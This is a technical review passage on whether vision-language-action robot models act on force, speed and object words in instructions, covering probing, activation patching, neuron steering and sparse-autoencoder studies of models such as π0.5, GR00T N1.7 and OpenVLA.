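The new words worked better in *Tactile-VLA*, where "firmly" and "rigidly" produced about as much force as "hard", and "gently" about as much as "softly". The choice of words may partly explain the difference, since "harder" is a form of a word in the training labels, whereas "forcefully" is less obviously similar in meaning to "firmly" and "tightly". A person told to pick up soup "forcefully" might also move faster instead of squeezing harder.

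### Trained words on real robots

Force words from the training labels still produce the same order of grip strength when the robot and the objects change. The *Tacinf* team fine-tuned models only on simulated data and ran them on a real xArm7. Across four models and three objects, the average measured grip was higher under firm instructions than under gentle ones in all 12 comparisons.

The differences were often small. One of the four models gripped a carton of Vitasoy with 20.1 newtons under firm instructions and 10.3 under gentle ones, but for a Coca-Cola the forces were 8.1 and 7.5. The model's average difference between firm and gentle grips fell from 12.5 newtons in simulation to 6.2 on the real arm. The team warns that the fingertip sensors are imprecise and suitable mainly for relative comparisons. In another test, with unfamiliar objects, the model requested more force for firm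 instructions than for gentle ones after training on any mixture that included recorded forces, but even with the best mixture it completed only 60% of the tasks.

The same model used more force for a "gentle" grip on cookies (10.4 newtons) than for a "firm" one on the Coca-Cola. As with the charger, the word raises or lowers the force from a level that depends on the object.

In *Opt2VLA*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave each word a fixed range of forces. They trained a model based on GR00T N1.7 to control the humanoid robot Digit in three tasks: wiping a table, pushing a box against the wall of a shelf, and lifting a box. In all three, "gently" meant up to about 7 newtons, "firmly" about 7 to 14, and "strongly" more than that.

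A version of the model without force feedback completed the task in 81.1% of 90 simulated episodes, but did so with a requested force that suited the word in only 53.3%. When the measured force also had to be close to the requested one, the figure fell to 40.0%. The best version, which received past joint torques and learned to predict future ones, reached 82.2% on this strictest measure. Its vision-language backbone was frozen, so the connection between word and force must have formed in the other components.

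A fixed force range makes it easy to score whether the robot followed an instruction, but the right force varies between objects and between people. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested only the three words and three tasks used in training, so the model could have treated the words as arbitrary codes. On the real Digit, the average requested forces fell within the intended ranges, but in wiping the controller missed its target force by an average of 7.0 newtons, about the width of a whole range.

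### Why ordinary robot data don't teach force words

Each of these teams had to create its own force labels. In *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that standard robot datasets contain labels such as "pick up the cup" but leave out directions such as "grasp tightly" or "make a gentle press". They call models trained on such data "force-blind". For their model, TaF-VLA, they collected more than 10,000 episodes and had a language model rewrite the instructions. They prompted it to consider how fragile, stiff or slippery the object is, and then to add phrases such as "gently secure", without numbers.

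This puts force words into the data, but it may not teach a model to follow them. The published prompt gives the language model the original task instruction but mentions no measurement of the force the operator used. If chocolate always comes with "gently" and a heavy car part always with "firmly", the word is as redundant as the target words in LIBERO's Object suite, and a model could still handle chocolate softly when told to grip it hard. To prevent this, the dataset would need both firm and gentle recordings of the same object, as in *Tabero*.

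TaF-VLA's experiments measure task success and don't compare the forces the robot applies when the instructions use different words. The model succeeded in 64.8% of trials on average, compared with 37.1% for a π0.5 model fine-tuned on the same data without touch. In a task that required lifting weights with tweezers, π0.5 never succeeded, however the team worded the instructions.

### Whether training unlocked knowledge or taught two forces

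Huang and colleagues conclude from the USB and charger results that the backbone's "prior knowledge already contains semantic understanding of physical interaction", and that a few demonstrations are enough to activate it. A more modest explanation is that the model learned one force for "softly" and one for "hard", and gives every other word a force based on how similar that word is to each of these two.

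Tejwani and colleagues built a system that uses the similarity between sentence embeddings to predict a force profile for a phrase outside its vocabulary. It can also describe forces in words. After training on "gently left" and "quickly up", it described an unfamiliar slow upward push as "slightly up". The system needs only examples of forces and a measure of which phrases are alike, not knowledge of what soft contact is like.

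Both explanations rely on pretraining, because a model learns from text that "gently" resembles "softly". In both, the exact forces came from the demonstrations. The explanations differ on what determines whether "gently" increases or reduces force. If the model relies on similarity, this comes entirely from the labels, whereas if the backbone's knowledge guides the arm, "gently" should favour less force even before anyone has paired a similar word with a soft movement.

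The forces for "gently" (0.75 newtons) and "firmly" (1.98) fit both explanations, unlocked knowledge and similarity between words. Huang and colleagues treat "harder" as some evidence against simple interpolation, because its 2.94 newtons exceed the 2.57 for "hard", and a model that only interpolates between two forces should stay between them. But the difference of 0.37 newtons is smaller than the variation among the baselines' forces, so it may be noise. The results for "forcefully" in *Tabero* count against unlocked knowledge. Similarity explains them more easily, since "lightly" and "forcefully" occur in the same kinds of sentence despite their opposite meanings, and a model may therefore represent them similarly.

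The best evidence that training unlocks knowledge already in the pretrained backbone comes from an experiment in *Tactile-VLA* that used no force words. The robot learned to grasp six objects with suitable force, from 50 demonstrations of each, and then had to pick up six unfamiliar ones. It lifted a blueberry without visibly deforming it in 10 out of 10 trials and a paper box in 9 out of 10, while π0 failed every time with both. The fragile objects in training were a pitaya and a melon, and a paper box doesn't look much like either, so the model may have used what the backbone learned about paper in pretraining. But it received touch signals throughout, so it could also have detected the box giving way. π0 had no force channel, so its failures don't show whether the pretrained knowledge mattered. A better comparison would have been a model with the force channel but without the pretrained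 weights.

Swapping the word labels would separate the two explanations. The experimenters would repeat the USB training with "softly" on the hard demonstrations and "hard" on the soft ones, then test "gently" and "firmly". If the model relies on similarity between words, "gently" should now produce about 2.5 newtons and "firmly" much less, and the swapped labels should be as easy to learn as the correct ones. If the backbone's knowledge independently affects force, "gently" should still produce less force than "firmly", or the model should need more demonstrations to learn the swapped labels.

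Swapping the labels "softly" and "hard" would leave one doubt, because a model that knew the usual meaning of "gently" might have worked out that force words are reversed in this dataset. Replacing the two labels with invented words would remove that doubt. If the robot then consistently used less force for "gently" than for "firmly", the difference would have to come from pretraining, because the training labels would contain no word similar to either. None of these teams reports either test, though both tests could use the existing 200 USB recordings with new labels.

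## Whether the instruction can be read from the model's internal states

A robot may ignore a word because its model has lost the word or because the model retains it but doesn't use it. Swapping instructions can't distinguish these cases, so researchers record the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer, and try to recover the instruction from them. Jiang and colleagues did this for object names and compared the results with what the robots picked up.

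### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. For each possible answer c, the probe multiplies the activation vector x by learned weights, adds a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score:

answer = the c with the largest w(c) · x + b(c)

To look for "gently" in the model's activations, a researcher would record them for many instructions with and without the word, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the activations encode the word, but not that the action expert uses it. The probe is not part of the model, and the model's later layers may use the activations differently.

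A probe can also score well by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which could learn that "walk" is a verb without any information about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

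selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels (both figures are invented), memorising words could account for nearly all of its accuracy on parts of speech.

The check assumes that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after finding that one of its probes reached 74.48% on a control task. The activations may contribute too, since a probe can memorise a label for "walk" only if the activations reveal that the word is "walk".

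### Robots that take the old object

For their behavioural test, Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction, for example replacing "ketchup" with "milk", in the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite and six scenes with real robots. The robot could see and reach all the objects, and the training data had included every object in the simulated scenes. The researchers recorded which object the robot clearly approached or tried to handle, and whether it completed the task with that object.

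The tests covered two VLAs and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict future camera images. LingBot-VA predicts images and movements together, while FastWAM stops predicting images after training.

| Setting | Model | Goes for the requested object | Goes for the old object | Completes the requested task | Completes the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
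| LIBERO-Object | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

The failures resemble those in LIBERO-CF and LangGap, and learning to predict images did not prevent them. A model can also take the scene shortcut when predicting images, since the first image of a familiar scene is enough to predict the rest of the video.

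The wording still affected every model. When Jiang and colleagues replaced every object name in an instruction with a random noun such as "volcano" or "trophy", success on the original Object tasks fell by 1.6 percentage points for π0.5 and by 16.2 for LingBot-VA. The change affected LingBot-VA much more, although LingBot-VA went for the requested object far less often than π0.5 did.

### A probe that reads the target's name

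Jiang and colleagues probed π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, but not the world-action models. Each of the ten LIBERO scenes had six possible targets, which gave 60 combinations of scene and requested target. For each combination, they averaged the activations of all the instruction's tokens at a given layer. They trained one probe to predict the target from these averages and another to predict the scene. The probes identified the target almost perfectly on held-out examples, both before and after the models were fine-tuned on the robot tasks, and the results for the real scenes were similar. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the robots' failures cannot come from a complete loss of the target's identity.

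That conclusion is sound, but the probe could hardly have failed. Every instruction follows the template "pick up the … and place it in the basket", so only the target's name varies, and a program that searched the text for that name would also be right every time. The average includes the activations of the name itself. There are only ten names, each used in six scenes, so the probe has usually seen the same name in training.

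A control task shows the problem. Suppose someone gave each of the ten names a different random number and trained the probe to predict the number. This would be the same task with the answers renamed, so the probe would score exactly the same and its selectivity would be zero. That would mean the probe's score can't distinguish a model that connects "milk" with a carton on the table from one that merely retains the word, not that the name is missing. Jiang and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang on the need for controls but describe no control task.

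Their argument needs only the weaker of these. Fine-tuning on redundant instructions might have taught the model to discard the target's name early on, but the probe shows that this didn't happen in the layers they examined. The study's title, *Encoded but Not in Control*, suggests that the model has worked out what the user wants and fails to act on it, but the probe gives no evidence of that.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report a similar contrast across five VLAs in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They varied the prompt, for example by changing the object name, adding a negation, or giving a motor instruction such as "Move slowly". Probes could easily decode the prompts, but four of the five models relied more on the image than on the prompt whenever the scene revealed the goal. Here too, a probe could succeed by detecting that the words differ.

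Testing a probe on words that were not in its training data would be more informative. The TempoBridge detector, built from only "quickly" and "slowly", came close to this when it recognised "rapidly". For objects, one could train a probe on "ketchup" and test it on "the red bottle".

### How much the instruction contributes to the movement

To see whether the instruction reaches the action at all, Jiang and colleagues used what they call an action lens. A VLA normally converts only its last layer's output into movement commands. The lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough picture of the movement as it takes shape. For the same image and the same starting noise, they compared the movement under a changed instruction with the movement under the original one:

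D = (1/d) · ‖ a(changed) − a(original) ‖²

Here, a is the predicted movement and d is the number of values in it. In all four models, naming an absent object generally changed the movement least, naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. D is the same whether the hand shifts towards the milk or away from it, so it measures only language sensitivity. The analysis also uses only one successful run per model.

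Jiang and colleagues next estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the action through attention. For each input token, they added up the vectors that attention passes from it to the action tokens, then divided the length of the sum by the total of these lengths across all input tokens. Instruction tokens accounted for 25.6–27.9% in π0.5 on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin (a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots), and 9.7% on the real robot. The figures for GR00T N1.7, in the same order, were 18.5–23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%. The researchers regard these contributions as weak.

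The share is a poor indicator of the instruction's influence. On RoboTwin, where the share was only 1.7%, replacing the instruction with a random sentence still cut π0.5's success rate from 72.8% to 48.9%. This measure also counts some of the instruction's influence as visual, because π0.5's image tokens attend to the instruction before the action tokens attend to the image tokens.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, compared a related measure with behaviour in OpenWAM, another world-action model. They measured how much image patches attended to the words that distinguished one instruction from another in the same scene. Across 24 instructions and two versions of the model, this attention had no detectable correlation with success (−0.01, confidence interval −0.25 to 0.21). It was about a fifth lower in a version they had trained longer to follow instructions.

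### Where the model looks when the target changes

Jiang and colleagues show an example in which the instruction changes from "tomato sauce" to "BBQ sauce". π0.5's attention from the target's name stays on the tomato sauce, which the robot picks up. This single example fits their account, but a larger set of measurements is evidence against it.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the requested object without changing the instruction, then measured how strongly the object's name attended to its new location in the image. Averaged over nine objects, this attention was 6.4 times the image average in the fine-tuned π0.5, but close to the average in the fine-tuned π0 and its variant π0-FAST. All three started from PaliGemma, which attended well to the moved object before any robot training. The two π0 models had already lost this ability after general robot training,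 before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

π0.5 could apparently find the object, but on five tasks it closed its gripper on the moved object in only 42 of 200 episodes. Mostly it went to the place where the object had stood during training.

Zhang and colleagues also ran instruction swaps like those of Jiang and colleagues. In most episodes, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood during training. This suggests that the word controls the arm, but directs it to a place learned in training instead of to the object in view.

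The two studies may be compatible. If the old target now stands where the milk stood in training, a robot that goes there will seem to have ignored the word "milk". In two of Zhang and colleagues' five tasks, the moved object did stand where another task's object had been in training. The instruction could therefore have had an effect, though not the right one, in some of the 86.5% of trials in which π0.5 went for the old object.

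### From targets to scenes

Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5's activations were organised. Jiang and colleagues used UMAP to project the averaged instruction activations onto two-dimensional maps. Before fine-tuning, instructions for the same object lay close together, but afterwards, in the middle layers, instructions were grouped by scene.

To put numbers on the shift, they split the activations into 12 components shared by the two versions of the model. They then asked how much of the variation in each component the scene and the target could explain:

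unique to the scene = R²(scene and target) − R²(target)

unique to the target = R²(scene and target) − R²(scene)

R² is the share of the variation explained. In a hypothetical case where the scene alone explained 50%, the target alone 30% and both together 75%, the scene's unique share would be 45% (75 − 30) and the target's 25% (75 − 50). From the second layer onward, fine-tuning increased the scene's unique share and reduced the target's in all 12 components.

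This is the study's most interesting result about the model's internal states, because it describes a change and not just the presence of a word. But a signal that accounts for little of the variation can still have a large effect. Wulff and Cangelosi found that in GR00T N1.7, replacing a direction word with its opposite, such as "left" with "right", had some of the largest estimated effects on the action but hardly changed the overall geometry of the activations.

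The comparison also lacks a fine-tuned model that follows instructions. Such a model might show the same shift towards scenes, in which case the shift wouldn't explain the failure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they present their internal findings "without establishing a causal mechanism for the failure".

### Probing the picture instead of the sentence

Ji and colleagues designed a probe that can't succeed by reading the target's name. It receives the activation of a single image patch and has to decide whether the patch belongs to the requested object. Each scene comes with at least two instructions for different objects, and the first image is identical, so the correct answer for a patch depends on the instruction. The score is the average of two rates:

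score = ½ · (target patches accepted + patches of other objects rejected)

A probe that only recognised objects, whatever the instruction, would score exactly 50%.

Averaged over 270 places in the network, the probe scored 51.5% on the original OpenWAM, which mostly failed to follow changed instructions. The score rose to 77.5% after Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the model on demonstrations in which the same image led to different tasks. The original model's representation of the picture evidently marked the requested object only weakly. Ji and colleagues argue that even this weak signal matters, based on experiments that amplify it.

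The scenes in this comparison came from the fine-tuning data, which may inflate the second model's results. On 15 separate scenes, a version with less fine-tuning scored 65.9% and completed 44.9% of attempts, compared with 51.4% and 7.2% for the original. Instructions with higher probe scores were also more likely to succeed, but with so few scenes the relationship was barely significant (p = 0.045), and within each model it could not be distinguished from noise.

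The model's internal state can also indicate which task the robot will carry out. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 45 runs in which π0.5 received an altered instruction and performed a familiar task other than the one it normally did in that scene. They compared the model's internal state with the states produced by the ten instructions it had trained on, using the same image throughout. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot performed. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

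That baseline, which the name probe lacks, shows that word overlap explains much of the result but not all of it. The internal state therefore contains some information about the robot's choice that is not in the wording.

The word "gently" doesn't refer to any part of the image, so a comparable probe would use the action expert's activations just before contact to predict whether the user had asked for a soft landing. It would be trained and tested on different phrasings of the request.

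### Whether robot training erases what the backbone knew

A model may retain a word after robot training but lose the knowledge attached to it. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having a robot answer questions by putting a cube on the correct one of two pictures on a table. The benchmark has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, and each question appears twice with the pictures swapped, so a robot that always chooses the left side scores 50%.

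For comparison, they asked the vision-language models behind the VLAs, before robot training, to find the correct picture and state its position in words. OpenVLA and its starting model, Prismatic, make the clearest pair:

| Category | Prismatic, answering in words | OpenVLA, answering by moving |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96% | 89% |
| Shape | 85% | 64% |
| Living things | 82% | 52% |
| Traffic signs | 76% | 46% |
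| Telling the time | 96% | 49% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% |
| Counting | 52% | 48% |

The high score for colour shows that OpenVLA could carry out the movement, so poor motor control doesn't explain the scores near 50%. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, found a similar pattern for this pair and suggests that models lose knowledge about subjects absent from the robot data.

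The same comparison fails for π0. Its starting model, PaliGemma, scored between 47% and 53% in every category, including 47% for colour, where π0 scored 86%. PaliGemma probably couldn't answer questions in this form, so its scores don't measure what it had learned.

Even for OpenVLA, a low score could mean either that robot training erased the knowledge or that the model no longer uses it to choose a movement. Kachaev and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict which side held the correct picture. This is a better test than naming the target, because the instruction never mentions the side. In π0, the best backbone layer reached 65.0% on average and the best layer of the action expert 55.4%. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, about a third of the signal remained:

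(55.4 − 50) / (65.0 − 50) = 0.36

For OpenVLA the figure was 0.77. So some knowledge seems to remain in the middle of the network but weaken closer to the action output. But the accuracies are modest, and choosing the best of many layers raises them somewhat by chance.

Testing a backbone with questions in words after robot training can give a much worse result. In *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so a score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, not that it had stopped recognising objects. One possible cause is the new action expert, which starts with random weights. According to *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*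 (2025), the training signal from the action expert can disturb the backbone.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSemanticBench*, asked robots harder questions, such as sums and school-level word problems, with lettered blocks as the possible answers. To separate knowledge from dexterity, they counted how often a robot grasped the right block among all the times it grasped any block, and rescaled the result so that 0 means chance and 1 means always right:

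score = (right blocks / blocks grasped − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

N is the number of blocks. Most of the nine models scored close to zero or below it. π0.5 did best, averaging 0.052. On simple arithmetic with four blocks it reached 0.113, meaning that about a third of the blocks it grasped were right, compared with the quarter expected by chance. Yu and colleagues point out that current language models answer most such questions correctly, but their example is Qwen3-4B, which is not π0.5's backbone. *STAGE* (2026) has the same limitation. In its examples, a separate vision-language model identifies the right object while the robot's model moves towards the wrong one. This shows that the question is answerable, but not that the robot's model represented the answer internally.

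A stricter comparison would have the same trained weights answer the same question once in words and once with a movement. That requires a VLA that can still produce text. None of Kachaev and colleagues' 12 categories concerns force or speed, but the test would be easy to extend to them. One could ask the model whether an egg needs a softer grip than a mug, then measure the force it uses to pick up each.

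## Changing internal states to see whether movement changes

Probes can read the target's name from π0.5's activations even when the arm reaches for another object. To find out whether an internal state moves the arm, researchers have to change that state while the model runs and observe how the robot's behaviour changes. They can add to the state, replace it with one copied from another run, or cut the connections that carry it. A state is sufficient for a behaviour if producing the state produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing the state stops the behaviour.

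### Adding, copying and blocking

Steering changes activations directly. The simplest version adds a vector u, which represents a concept such as "slow", to the activation vector h at some layer:

h′ = h + α · u

The number α sets the strength of the push. If the arm slows down, the state is enough to slow it, at least at that strength. This doesn't show that the model uses the state when someone writes "slowly", because the experimenter put the state there.

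Activation patching copies a state from one run into another run that usually differs only in its instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi define the effect of a layer as

effect = M(changed run, with the layer's state copied from the original run) − M(changed run)

M can be any number that describes the output. In their experiments, it is the action expert's error, measured against the recorded demonstration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 0.04 when the instruction says "left plate" and 0.10 when it says "right plate". If copying one layer's state from the "left" run into the "right" run lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.05, the effect is −0.05, and that state is almost sufficient to restore the original prediction. Copying the layer's state from the "right" run into the "left" run tests whether the original state was necessary.

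Attention blocking, or knockout, cuts a connection between tokens. Token i takes information from token j in proportion to the attention weight

w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k))

where s is a relevance score that the network computes. Setting s(i, j) to minus infinity makes the weight zero. Token i then gets nothing directly from token j, although the same information may still arrive through a third token. If the behaviour disappears, the connection was necessary for it. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, accordingly describe knockout as a test of necessity, and patching as a test of sufficiency and of whether a state passes an effect along.

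Blocking can only remove an effect that already exists, and an unmodified π0.5 hardly slows down for "slowly", so cutting that word's connections to the arm would reveal little. Steering is more useful for manner words because it may bring out an ability that the robot doesn't use when given the instruction alone.

All three methods can also disrupt a model by putting it into a state that never occurred in training. The usual control is a random change of the same size. If the random change has the same effect, the concept did not cause it.

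### Neurons for "slow" and "up"

Häon and colleagues steered individual neurons in the backbone. Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, and its output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + fₘ(x)·wₘ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i for the input x, and wᵢ is a vector that stays fixed after training. This vector has the same form as the final vectors from which a language model predicts its next token, so one can compute which tokens it makes more likely. For one neuron in π0-FAST, the top ten tokens include "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer", which makes it a candidate "slow" neuron. The method labels a neuron by its effect on text, without using any movement data.

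To check whether such neurons remain after robot training, Häon and colleagues randomly sampled ten neurons from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0. About the same share of neurons in both models had a common pattern in at least 4 of their top 30 tokens. After robot training, tokens that stand for movement commands also appeared in every layer. One of the "slow" neurons promotes "slow", "slowly" and several of these action tokens, which hints at a link between the word and particular movements.

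To steer, they choose a cluster of neurons S and overwrite their activity with a fixed number:

f̃ᵢ = α if neuron i is in S, and f̃ᵢ = fᵢ(x) otherwise

Setting each neuron in the cluster to α changes the layer's output by the sum of (α − fᵢ(x))·wᵢ over the cluster. The neurons keep the value α at every step of the task, whatever the camera shows.

Häon and colleagues picked "fast" and "slow" neurons in OpenVLA by hand, in clusters of 10 or 20, and set them to values between 2 and 20. For each setting, they ran each of LIBERO's ten long tasks ten times in simulation. On average, the hand's displacement was 27.73% larger with the "fast" cluster than with the "slow" one, and in the most extreme setting it was 148.54% larger. The effect sizes (the difference divided by the spread of the data) ranged from −0.091, which is close to zero and has the wrong sign, to 1.419, which is large.

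So the "fast" neurons didn't increase movement in every setting, although the average effect is clearly in the expected direction. The experiment compares the two clusters with each other, so we can't tell whether one sped the arm up or the other slowed it down. Häon and colleagues don't report how often the steered robot still completed its tasks.

Häon and colleagues chose the neurons for "up" automatically. They described each neuron by a weighted average of its top five tokens, grouped similar neurons, and took the group closest to the word "up". Activating groups drawn from anywhere in the network moved the hand by an average of 0.098 along the y-axis. Groups from the second half of the network moved it by 0.086, and groups from the first half by only 0.007. These differences were small compared with the variation between runs, and they don't say whether the y-axis is vertical.

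### The same method on a real arm

Häon and colleagues then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a UR5 arm. In 75 demonstrations, the operator carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, always with the label "place penguin in basket". In another 120, the operator put a toy seal on a plate at a slow, medium or fast speed, and the label named only the plate. The model therefore saw low and slow movements, but these labels didn't identify them as low or slow.

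Häon and colleagues set six neurons per concept to 10 and made ten runs for each condition. Steering the "low" cluster produced the lowest paths, and steering the "slow" cluster produced the smallest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" clusters gave about the same results as no steering. They suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. Steering six random neurons had little effect, so the effects of "low" and "slow" don't seem to come only from disturbing the model.

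The arm carried out the steered commands in the height test but not in the speed test. To compare speeds in identical situations, Häon and colleagues computed the steered predictions at every step but executed the unsteered command, so all versions received the same images. As a result, no robot arm moved slowly because of the "slow" neurons, and nobody knows whether it would still have put the seal on the plate if it had.

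The cluster names are imprecise. Häon and colleagues searched for "safe" as well as "slow", and three of the six neurons in the "slow" cluster promote "safe" and related words instead of "slow". Two of the six "low" neurons also have "high" among their top tokens, so they may concern height in general.

They also added the words to the instruction, as in "slow safe place seal on blue plate". This had a weaker effect than steering in both tasks. The phrase is ungrammatical, and "slowly place the seal on the blue plate" would have been a fairer test. But Lee and colleagues used ordinary phrasing with π0.5, and the robot barely responded to that either.

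The labels in the fine-tuning data can't have taught the model which movements were slow, so it must have learned the connection before fine-tuning. Häon and colleagues credit pretraining, but the connection could also come from π0-FAST's earlier robot training data, whose instructions they had no access to. In either case, the steered model had recently been trained on slow movements, so steering may have selected a movement it had already learned. The experiment doesn't show that the same neurons could slow down a model trained on only one speed.

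They give "careful" as an example of a concept one could steer, but they never tested it in simulation or on the arm. The closest they came was the "safe" half of the "slow" cluster. A slower prediction would be weak evidence of care, and they warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". "Gently" is also untested because they measured no forces.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a concept may be spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to separate the concepts. It turns an activation vector h into a long list of numbers z, sets nearly all of them to zero, and rebuilds h from the rest:

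z = TopK(W·h + b)

ĥ = D·z + c

TopK keeps only the largest values, about 64 per token in the studies below. Each position in the list is a "feature". To strengthen or weaken feature i, the experimenter multiplies it by α and adds the resulting difference to the original activation:

h′ = h + (α − 1) · zᵢ · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the column of D that belongs to the feature. At α = 0 the feature is gone. Because the formula multiplies zᵢ, it does nothing to a feature that is currently zero, as Grant and colleagues point out. If "slowly" never activates the relevant feature, no value of α will help, and the experimenter has to add the vector outright.

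To work out what individual features do, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features that change at important moments of a task. Their software finds the points needed to approximate the path of the robot's hand, groups similar points into events such as an approach or a release, and ranks features by how sharply their activity changes at those events. Suppressing single features from this ranking measurably lowered OpenVLA's success. In π0.5, changing single features barely affected the backbone, but changing almost any selection of high-scoring features made the action expert fail.

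These experiments mostly find features the robot needs rather than features that control how it moves. Jin and colleagues did observe edits that changed the motion in ways a success rate doesn't capture. But they identify events only from the path of the hand, so they would not detect a firmer grip on the same path. They leave contact and force to future work.

A collapse in OpenVLA's performance after an edit is weak evidence that the edited concept mattered, because the editing method alone can cause one. At layer 16, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations. Yet when Jin and colleagues replaced the activations with the SAE's copy, without changing any feature, average success fell from 68.0% to zero. A tiny error can put one of OpenVLA's commands in the wrong bin, and the mistakes accumulate. π0.5, whose commands have no bins, kept at least 95% success in the same test.

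The lack of an effect is also hard to interpret. When Grant and colleagues removed one feature at a time, success did not change in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. They take this as a sign that models store concepts redundantly. If so, a feature can matter even when the robot succeeds without it.

### Which words affect the predicted action

Wulff and Cangelosi used patching to compare kinds of words. They took 10,000 moments from recordings of LIBERO's ten long tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: using a synonym, using a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction ("right" for "left"), naming an object that appears in no LIBERO scene, or removing the text. Then they measured how much each layer of the action expert contributed to the change in error.

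Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer, so for most of the work they used a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

effect ≈ (original state − changed state) · (gradient of M)

The gradient describes how M would respond to a very small change in the state, and the estimate assumes that a larger change produces a proportionally larger response. This works well for GR00T N1.7, where the correlation between estimated and exact effects is 0.946, but for π0.5 the correlation is only 0.089.

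Reversed directions had far larger estimated effects than synonyms in both models. In GR00T N1.7, naming an object that wasn't there had about as small an effect as using a synonym. For π0.5, the exact method also found strong effects for directions at several layers, but their sign was opposite to the estimate's. By the formula above, restoring the original state at those layers reduced the error, as expected if they carry the direction. The main finding therefore holds for GR00T N1.7, but the details for π0.5 are less certain.

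Both models respond to small differences in wording when these change which movement is correct. A pair such as "left" and "right" is only partly comparable to "quickly" and "slowly", because Wulff and Cangelosi reversed words in phrases like "the left plate", where the direction identifies the target object, not how to move. They did not test manner words.

### Putting one task's state into another

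Grant and colleagues recorded the action expert's activations during task A, then had π0.5 attempt task B while they replaced the expert's activations at every step with those from A. The resulting commands were closer in direction to those of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. By a stricter measure, which compares the shape of the whole path, 87.0% of 338 episodes were closer to A. With a random change of the same size, 45.5% were closer to A, about what chance would produce.

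A real UR10e arm performed the injected task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. The experimenters then moved the object from task A by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper even if nothing was there. Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

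The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. The researchers overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers for all 50 commands in the chunk, which left the rest of the network almost nothing to compute. In their own check, when they also reused the starting noise from task A, as they did on the real arm, the predicted action was identical to task A's. The injection was therefore nearly the same as replaying recorded commands, and a replay misses a moved object whatever the model has learned. Without the injection, the same policy reached the moved object.

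A second experiment, in the backbone, is more informative about language. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with an equally long string of function words, so the input no longer specified which of LIBERO's Goal tasks to do. Then they edited the activations at those words' positions. One edit replaced them with activations from runs with the true instruction. Another added a single vector to every position, the average difference in activations between the true instruction and the filler. A third added a separate difference at each position. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

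| Instruction and edit | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, states copied from the true instruction | 137 of 150 | not tested | not tested |
| Filler, one added vector | 113 of 150 | not tested | not tested |
| Filler, a separate vector at each position | not tested | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
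| Filler, random vector of the same size | 6 of 150 | 10 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, edit from a different task | 2 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

A single direction in an early layer of π0.5's backbone is usually enough to make the robot carry out a particular task. Two other models, SmolVLA and X-VLA, also responded to similar edits, but OpenVLA-OFT did not. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 after failing at layers 9 and 13, so the model seems to process the instruction in its early layers.

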